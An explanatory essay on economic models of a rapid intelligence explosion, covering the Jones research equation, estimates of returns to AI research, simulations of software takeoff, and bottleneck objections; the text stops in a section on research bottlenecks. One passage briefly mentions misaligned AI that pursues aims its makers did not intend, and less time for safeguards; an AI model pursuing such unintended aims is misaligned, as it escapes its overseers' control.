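# Economic models of a rapid intelligence explosion and what they assume about the world afterwards

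## What economists mean by an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones, and AI far surpasses human ability in a short time. The idea comes from computing, and for decades people debated it mostly without equations. Economists applied equations they had already developed to study how research depends on the results of earlier research.

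The takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much or all of the research. The post-takeoff period comes after it, when AI can do nearly all economically valuable work. Economists use some models to study whether progress would keep speeding up during the takeoff without further help from people. They use others to study what people in the post-takeoff world own, what they earn and whether they survive.

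### Good's argument

The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

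Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, remarks that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". Good's premise that each machine can design a better one leaves open how much better the new machine is and how long it takes to design. Suppose each machine improves on its designer by half as much as that designer improved on its own. Every machine is then better than the last, as Good supposed, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, stated the missing premise that an increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design.

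That premise may be false, or may hold only for a while. Economists therefore assume that an explosion happens only if a certain quantity is large enough, and they try to work out which quantity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for an explosion. They argue that it isn't sufficient, because new ideas may get harder to find or some other input may limit the research.

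### The Jones research equation

Most of these models start from an equation that had nothing to do with AI. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was trying to repair the growth theory of his day, which implied that a larger research effort should bring faster growth. The record of the industrialised countries did not fit. His research equation, in the notation now usual in the AI literature, is

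dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The two exponents contain the model's main economic assumptions.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. With λ = 0.5, it multiplies progress by only 1.41, because researchers repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

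The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as A rises, an effect called "fishing out". When β is above zero, a fixed team of researchers raises A by a shrinking percentage as A grows, because the easy discoveries have already been made. If β were zero, the percentage would stay the same every year.

If β is positive and the number of human researchers is fixed, growth in A therefore slows. Steady growth requires a rising number of researchers, which is why the long-run growth rate in Jones's model depends on population growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has likewise taken an ever-larger research effort.

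People can supply that growing effort if better technology feeds more people and more people have more ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) cites 1993 work by Michael Kremer, which found that economic growth rates over the last million years of human history were roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. This feedback loop is slow because it depends on births and upbringing, but with AI researchers it can run through software instead.

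### Putting AI in the place of the researchers

In the AI version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. A doubles when the need halves. Suppose AI does all the research and can do it as well as people can. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of chips, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses them:

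L = C · A

A better algorithm enlarges the whole workforce at once because every copy of an AI system can run on the improved software. Jones calls ideas "nonrivalrous", meaning that one person's use of a cryptographic method, for example, doesn't limit anyone else's use of it.

Putting C · A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

A now feeds into its own growth twice, once through the difficulty of finding ideas and once through the size of the workforce. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

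growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The stock of chips stays fixed, so only the last factor changes over time. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling raises the growth rate, and the result is a software-only explosion, in which progress accelerates with no new chips and no human labour.

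The usual way to write the condition is as a ratio:

r = λ/β, and acceleration requires r above 1

Economists call r the returns to research. With λ = 1 it has a simple reading, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It also links the AI case to ordinary industries: where research effort has grown steadily for a long time, the growth rate of technology settles at r times the growth rate of effort. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the notation. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two quantities cross 1 at the same point but are otherwise different numbers.)

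The derivation rests on strong simplifications. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion to a longer paper on estimating r, lists some of them. The model holds the stock of chips fixed, which biases it against an explosion. It also assumes that thinking alone drives progress, which biases it toward one, because real AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Finally, A should strictly measure how efficiently an AI system runs, but some of the available data measure how efficiently it trains.

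The AI workers in this model don't become more intelligent. A larger A means that the same chips can run more workers of the same quality, so Ord suggests that "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be more accurate than "intelligence explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would. But he also cautions that a system with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work where there is no clean test of whether an answer is good.

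### Three worked cases

Let λ = 1, so that twice the workforce does twice the research, and suppose the first doubling of A takes one year. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes less time than the last if 2^β is less than 2, and more time if it is greater than 2.

| r | β | Work per doubling, relative to the one before | Time per doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (A up 1,024-fold) |
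|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times the work of the one before, but the workforce is twice the size, so it finishes in 1.41/2 = 0.71 of the time. The first doubling takes 1 year, the next three take 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35 years, and the tenth takes about 16 days. Infinitely many doublings take only 1/(1 − 0.71) times as long as the first, or about 3.4 years with the unrounded ratio, and at that date the equation gives an infinite A.

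With r = 1, the workforce and the work grow at the same rate, so every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. Economists call this a knife-edge because even a slight change in either exponent makes growth speed up or slow down.

With r = 0.5, each doubling of A requires four times the work of the last but has only twice the workforce, so the doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years. A rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Forecasters call this outcome a "fizzle" and the opposite one "foom", but in this model growth in a fizzle slows but never stops. A fizzle can also start fast. If automating research made the first doubling take a month instead of a year, the first four doublings, a sixteenfold gain, would take 15 months even with r = 0.5.

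So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is still 2, but heavy duplication of effort reduces the benefit of each increase in workforce. Each doubling then takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 6.3 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 3.4 times. If β is zero and λ is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In Ord's retelling, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds, and if the first doubling takes two years, the whole infinite series takes four.

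A nuclear chain reaction, the usual comparison for an intelligence explosion, grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, which corresponds to r = 1. Yudkowsky describes the first man-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down. The comparison can mislead because the doubling time keeps shrinking when r is above 1.

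Nobody yet knows whether the true figure for AI research is above or below 1. Epoch AI's early estimates for various kinds of software ranged from below 1 to above it, and a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the current feedback loop below the threshold but strengthening.

### Why nobody expects infinity

Growth is *exponential* when its percentage rate stays constant, and *super-exponential* when it eventually outruns every exponential. In the Jones equation with r above 1, growth is *hyperbolic*, and A goes to infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and Ord calls any growth path that has one *singular*, whether or not it is hyperbolic. "Singularity" here refers only to this property of an equation.

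In the basic model, acceleration and a singularity always occur together, but only because the equation uses a fixed power of A. Ord gives a counterexample, dA/dt = A · log(A), in which A grows doubly exponentially, faster than any exponential, but stays finite at every date. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach a singularity, though many readers of the economic literature would take those first months for the start of a hyperbola. Ord also argues that a singularity is even harder to produce once a model allows for the time each round of research takes.

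Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Most other writers use "intelligence explosion" for a self-sustaining acceleration that quickly carries AI far past human ability. This looser sense is more useful because the infinity in the stricter definition is not a forecast.

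Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone in the field believes A will actually become infinite. The equation describes A's growth only until some limit takes effect. Biologists similarly model a young population as growing exponentially, knowing that crowding will later slow its growth. AI might be limited by how good an algorithm can be on a given chip, by what can be learned from the available data, or by some flaw in the system that began the process. The exponents may also change over time, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that self-sustaining acceleration at one moment does not guarantee it later.

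The model can still be useful if progress has a limit. In the earlier case with r = 2, if progress stopped abruptly after ten doublings, the curve would be right for the first 3.3 of its 3.4 years, covering a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and wrong only for the last 39 days or so. A takeoff model of this kind can give reasons to expect a rapid rise, but its equation has no ceiling, so the size of the rise has to be estimated some other way.

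### Three questions in one word

In an earlier essay, Good (1962) considered several consequences of such machines together. He expected research on the most pressing problems to make "giant strides every month", with human scientists perhaps taking a back seat, and went on to discuss overpopulation and unemployment in the same passage. The term "explosion" still covers faster progress in AI software, faster economic growth, and what happens to people. Economists can model one of these without settling the others.

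The Jones equation with AI labour describes how software, A, improves, and does not include national income. Cunningham and colleagues show how software can improve explosively without explosive economic growth. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones need to be part of the feedback loop. AI might become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and so speed up its own development, while work that is harder to check changes slowly.

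Explosive economic growth is also possible without the intelligence explosion that Good had in mind. Yudkowsky insists that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic speedup, citing the economist Robin Hanson's work of the 1990s as an example. Hanson imagined computers running emulations of scanned human brains, so that anyone who bought more computers could have more skilled workers. He concluded that the world economy might double in a matter of months, but he did not try to model a mind smarter than any existing human.

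The equation has even less to do with what happens to people. Human researchers drop out when C · A replaces L, and no later step in the derivation reintroduces people as workers, owners or casualties. A path with r = 2 is the same whether everyone shares in the gains or no one survives. Economists who write about takeoff do discuss these outcomes, but alongside the mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, give several reasons why speed might matter to people, in words rather than variables: higher adjustment costs for workers, institutions that lag behind, large gaps in power between firms or states, and less time to put safeguards in place against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

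In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often leave out that condition, and the research equation has no term for whether the machine is docile.

Models of what happens to people usually begin where takeoff models stop. They assume that AI can already do nearly all valuable work, then derive wages, the return on capital and who receives the income. This requires specifying how many people are alive at the start, who owns the chips, and whether anyone can enforce that ownership. A takeoff model ends with a value of A and includes none of this information, so whoever builds the post-takeoff model has to assume it.

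## The case that automated AI research leads to an explosion

In the basic model, software progress accelerates on its own only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. People who take an explosion seriously have tried to show that r is probably above 1, and then to estimate how far the acceleration would go before software could improve no further.

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked how much extra cognition an AI system would gain by using its cognition to improve itself, and how much it would then gain by reinvesting that. He drew on chess programs, the evolution of the human brain and economic growth, and expected an explosion that might last anywhere from seconds to years. More recent advocates use narrower evidence and reach more moderate conclusions. They look at how much research it has taken to make AI software more efficient and ask what would happen if AI did that research.

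### Software progress compared with research effort

Eth and Davidson set out this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume AI systems can do every task in AI research, from choosing the questions to training the next model. They hold hardware fixed and use "software" to mean everything else that makes AI better, including training methods, data, and scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a problem in stages). They also assume that companies pursue their short-term interests and that nobody steps in to slow them down.

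The argument begins with the number of AI researchers that could be put to work. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the models of early 2025, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first systems to match human experts might need a great deal of computing power to run. If each copy took thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But efficiency gains would soon reduce the computing power needed. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the doubling time of AI efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two months.

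That is a single jump in speed, and progress could slow down again straight afterwards. To find out whether it would, Eth and Davidson estimate r from the years when people did the research, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, the median improvement on large problems was 28 per cent a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives an r of 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind it are questionable.

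They put more weight on image recognition, where Epoch AI compared training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field and got a median r of 1.4. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.8 and 2.4, so even the best data are consistent with a value below 1. Epoch's central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

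The rest of the estimate is judgement. Fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r. Software also gives AI new abilities that efficiency figures miss, and counting these might double r again. Eth and Davidson guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, which wouldn't be the case in a software-only explosion. The geometric midpoint of the final range is 1, exactly the threshold for an explosion. They cautiously conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it.

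Software progress could be fast at first even if it later fizzles out. If software doubles in the first month after full automation, it improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year when r = 0.7. With the same first month but r = 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

Two obstacles could delay or prevent an explosion even if r is above 1. The first is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, that AI researchers could run small experiments and extrapolate from them, and that abundant labour would mean fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments. The second is that training a new model can take months. They reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer can cut the training time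 to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They expect training times to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though Ord finds that the time each round of improvement takes matters much more than this suggests.

### How far and how fast

Knowing that r is above 1 isn't enough to work out how big the explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden address this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They use the Jones equation but also assume that research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and that software can improve only up to a limit.

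With A for the level of software, L for AI labour and C for experimental compute, their equation is

dA/dt = constant · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · A^(1−β)

L grows in proportion to A, and C never changes. The new exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour in research, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.5. The returns to research become

r = αλ/β

With their median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, r is 1.2. If research needed only labour, the same λ and β would give 2.4, so the need for experiments halves r. But the formula also makes it fairly easy to substitute labour for compute, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Other economists dispute its assumption that more labour always speeds up research, however scarce chips are.

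The simulation starts on the day AI has fully automated research at one AI company. It uses three main numbers and a fourth, p = αλ, which measures how much extra workers help when they work in parallel. At the median p of 0.3, doubling the workforce overnight makes research 23 per cent faster.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
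| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**The initial speed-up.** Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. They collect estimates of how much faster software would then improve. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that work out at about 10 times. When the same people estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the figure rose to 28. The simulation's research formula gives 15, because thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many workers contributes a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8.

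Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, lower than any of these figures, because weaker AI systems would already have made the easier improvements. This is their most conservative choice, but it is still a guess about an event with no precedent, and most of the evidence for it comes from asking people.

**The returns to research.** The starting point is again Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition, which Davidson and Houlden adjust five times.

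| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| A more capable model is worth more than extra copies of the old one | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
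| Software moves closer to its limits before full automation, assumed for 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The evidence for these steps varies a lot. The factor of 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months.

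The final value is close to the one they started with only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the factor of 2 for capability, the same calculation would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency alone and get about 1 to 2, but that check leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware and for approaching limits, which lower their main estimate from 4 to 1.2.

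To estimate how far AI could improve on a fixed amount of hardware, Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning uses brain activity roughly equivalent to 10^24 computing operations, and they assume that training the first system to automate AI research will take about 10^28. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at a factor of between 100 and 1 million.

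Next they estimate how far a learning process could improve on human learning. The brain may be badly undertrained, with far more connections than a human lifetime provides data for, and they think correcting this could give a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. Better teaching material might add a gain of 3 to 300 times. They include smaller gains for time spent on irrelevant subjects, the brain's physical constraints, differences between people, better learning algorithms and better communication between copies. Multiplied together, the seven gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

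The total gain is between 6 and 16 factors of ten. Training compute and efficiency have together grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress. The paper calls this a massive remaining uncertainty and notes that gains on this scale would far exceed any on record. The best example it cites is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

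### Running the simulation

The simulation proceeds one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take about 11 days. Each doubling then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. At the medians this is 0.97, a reduction of only about 3 per cent. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling, so even an accelerating run eventually slows down.

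They measure the result in years of overall AI progress. They assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power, so when the chips stay fixed, a year of overall progress takes twice as many software doublings as a year of recent progress did, or eight. The median distance to the ceiling, 11 years, is therefore 88 doublings. The table below applies the rule to the first year for three starting values of r, with all other parameters at their medians.

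| Starting r | Doublings in the first year | Years of AI progress | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 1.5 | Progress slows from the start |
| 1.2 | 35 | 4.4 | Progress speeds up for about five months, then slows |
| 2.4 | 82 | 10 | Progress accelerates sharply and nearly reaches the ceiling within six months |

The middle row shows that the feedback loop contributes little at the median. The doubling time falls from 11 days to just under 9, then rises again. If the loop had no net effect, the doubling time would stay at 11 days and software would still double 32 times in the year, which amounts to four years of progress. So nearly all of the compression comes from the initial speed-up, and the loop mainly keeps progress from slowing down too soon. The loop becomes the main driver only when r is higher, and the ceiling then determines how much progress is possible in the year.

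Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. They use a uniform distribution for the distance to the ceiling and log-uniform distributions for the rest, so intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. The results are the probabilities that some period of the given length contains at least the given amount of progress.

| Years of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
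|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 or more | 18% | 12% |

AI progressed from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years, and from there to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, in another three. In the simulation, a step of that size starts from systems that already match the best human experts in AI research. By a rough calculation, the model implies a probability of about 20 per cent that the explosion would be faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either about thirty factors of ten in efficiency gains or a completely new approach to AI.

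Davidson and Houlden also try two variations. In one, developers must retrain each new generation from scratch and use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the training runs. This changes the results by no more than two percentage points. In the other, AI takes over research gradually, so the simulation begins earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling that is further away. The probability of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, at 59 per cent, but the probability of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to the more generous parameters.

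### How much rests on judgement

One could object that these probabilities are calculated from inputs that are mostly opinions. Davidson and Houlden largely agree. They describe the results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement" and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

Their estimate of about 60 per cent for the probability that progress accelerates at all follows directly from the range they chose for r. In a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, 58 per cent of the probability lies above 1. If the median were 0.8 instead of 1.2, with the same proportional width, the figure would be 40 per cent. Evidence informs the median, but any single multiplication in their chain of adjustments shifts it by more than the difference between 0.8 and 1.2.

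They answer that the broad conclusion holds even under changes that would make the exact numbers wrong. They think AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change of approach. They also say that holding the stock of chips fixed is conservative, since companies would probably keep buying more. They have put the model online so that anyone who disagrees can enter other values.

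This is a reasonable defence of the threefold claim, which mostly needs a large initial speed-up and an r that isn't far below 1. It is a weaker defence of the tenfold claim, which needs a ceiling at least ten years of progress away and an r that stays favourable until software is close to that ceiling. The paper itself calls this plausible but unlikely. It also assumes that no company pauses to check whether its systems are safe or to let people understand what has changed. Its method of lowering r near the ceiling isn't based on data, and it acknowledges that returns might collapse much earlier or hold up until the very end.

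### Loops through hardware and the economy

A software-only model leaves out the ways AI could improve chips and increase their supply. AI can help design better chips, and it can raise economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) combines these effects in a single model of economic growth.

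In these models, research is a network of sectors, such as software and computer hardware, linked by two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve both chips and algorithms. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and higher output finances more computing power and more research. Each sector has diminishing returns, but if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome them, growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, for the whole economy as well as for AI.

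A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Suppose that firms spend a constant share of output on chips, that the number of human workers is fixed, and that the only technologies that improve are hardware and software. AI labour then grows for three reasons: firms spend more on chips, each dollar buys more computing power, and better software gets more work out of it. Let AI do a share f of the tasks in every sector, and let r_H and r_S be the returns to research in hardware and software. One per cent more AI labour eventually raises output by f per cent, hardware quality by f · r_H per cent and software by f · r_S per cent. The total feeds back into AI labour, so growth is explosive if

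f · (1 + r_H + r_S) is greater than 1

For graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on, Eth and Davidson cite a historical r of about 5, which they say may be too high. With r_H = 5 and Epoch's 1.4 for software, f has to exceed 1/7.4, or 13.5 per cent. No single loop comes close to explosive growth at that level of automation, but the loops combined produce it once f passes the threshold.

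The full model gives nearly the same threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their research, reports that automating about 13 per cent of tasks is enough if the share is equal in every sector. The condition depends only on labour's current share of national income, the diminishing returns in each technology and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. The figures for diminishing returns come from two earlier studies, a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find and a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on progress in language-model algorithms.

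Automation matters more in hardware research because returns there have historically diminished much more slowly than elsewhere. The column estimates that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final production (the making of ordinary goods and services). In the simplified version the ratio equals r_H, which would make it five. The multiple depends on how the sectors are modelled and which record of hardware progress is used, but automating hardware research has a much larger effect in both calculations. The 13 per cent threshold also depends on these choices. In the simplified version, halving r_H to 2.5 raises it to 20 per cent.

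Growth also rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth, while automating 13 per cent would make it explosive. Feedback loops generally behave this way. If each round of a loop adds half as much as the round before, the total is twice the first round (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). If each round adds nine-tenths as much, the total is ten times the first round, and if each adds more than the one before, the total grows without limit.

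The best-known result of the paper concerns uneven automation. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 per cent of tasks in every other sector, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simplified condition helps to explain why so little automation elsewhere is enough. With 5 per cent of tasks in production and in hardware research, and all of those in software, it becomes

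0.05 + 0.05 · 5 + r_S greater than 1

which holds for any r_S above 0.7. Software research that would fizzle by itself can therefore become explosive with a little help from better chips and higher output. That would make much of the disagreement over whether r for software is slightly above or slightly below 1 less important than it seems in a software-only model.

Davidson and colleagues describe the calibration behind the six-year figure as illustrative and back-of-the-envelope. The six years begin after AI has fully automated software research, which the simulation takes as given. Even past the threshold, they say, output might take many decades to diverge if the loops are only just strong enough. All these figures describe what the equations allow. Korinek, one of the four authors, now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a stake in the subject, though he did this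 research at the University of Virginia.

The most important assumption behind both the 13 per cent threshold and the six-year simulation is that abundant AI labour in some tasks can make up for scarce human labour in others, so tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. In weak-link models, those tasks do become a bottleneck, and the benefit of adding more AI workers shrinks as their number grows. Davidson and colleagues believe that such bottlenecks are an important part of the economics of AI. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but a fixed share such as 13 per cent then no longer determines whether it is.

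## The case that bottlenecks prevent one

In a weak-link model, AI can do a great deal of research without causing an intelligence explosion, because whatever it can't do or speed up limits the overall rate of progress.

The idea is much older than the debate about AI. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving services grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As food got cheaper, people didn't eat proportionally more of it, but spent the savings on things that machines had not made cheap.

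### A paper that both sides cite

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to AI. They treat research as a range of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and ask what happens when machines take over some of the tasks and no more are automated after that.

Whether bottlenecks prevent an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If it is below 1, automation gives a one-off gain by letting the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. After that, machines multiply but researchers don't, so the pace of research depends only on the researchers, and the long-run growth rate returns to what it was. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the same automation raises the growth rate permanently. If it is above 1, researchers aren't essential, and incomes can become infinite in finite time even without further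 automation. Aghion and colleagues give this last result as a reason to think the elasticity is below 1.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows exponentially. Technology can then grow steadily even if the number of researchers never rises.

The same paper also derives singularities. If machines do every task in producing goods, the growth rate keeps rising but stays finite at every date. If they do every task in research, the economy reaches infinite income in finite time, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. (In the Jones equation with λ = 1, this condition means β < 1, so r > 1.) With an elasticity of exactly 1, partial automation can also produce infinite income in finite time if it goes far enough. Charles Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof of this partial-automation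 result as wrong, and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.

So advocates and sceptics can both cite the paper accurately. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes an elasticity of 1 and full automation, while the sceptics assume an elasticity below 1 and expect people to keep doing some tasks for a long time.

Aghion and colleagues also describe limits that full automation would not remove. AI may be a better fisherman for ideas, but it "would not change what is in the pond". Natural laws limit some technologies. Carnot's theorem caps the efficiency of power plants, for example, whereas computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War. If each invention displaces the last one almost at once, nobody can profit from the part of the work that still needs people, so investment in it might stop. AI might ease one limit, because human researchers can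 each master only a shrinking share of what is known and AI may be able to master far more.

### A thousand times the labour and the same experiments

A small example shows how much depends on the elasticity. Let research need two inputs, cognitive labour L and experiments E, with equal weights, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of substitution σ (sigma), research output is

(½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

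If AI raises cognitive labour a thousandfold while experiments stay fixed, output at σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) is 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or 1.998. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L · E, and output is about 32. At σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5), output is (15.8 + 0.5)², or about 266.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
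| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments is below 1, the first tenfold increase in labour brings nearly all the gain that adding labour can ever bring. After that, research speeds up only as fast as experiments do.

An elasticity of 0.5 would stop a software-only explosion early. Davidson and Houlden's formula, r = αλ/β, keeps the weight of labour, α, at 0.5 however much labour there is. With an elasticity of 0.5, α would instead fall to 0.09 after a tenfold increase in labour, and their median values would then give an r of 0.2 instead of 1.2. r would drop below 1, the threshold for an explosion, once labour had grown by only 40%. The large initial speed-up would also shrink, since much of it comes from having far more labour.

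### The marginal returns to intelligence

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what else limits the work once intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Charles Jones, the deviser of the Jones equation, turned that question into a formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His model describes a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on machines and human labour to get as much progress per dollar as it can. The effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones measures the strength of the bottlenecks with a parameter whose value, in his preferred case, corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

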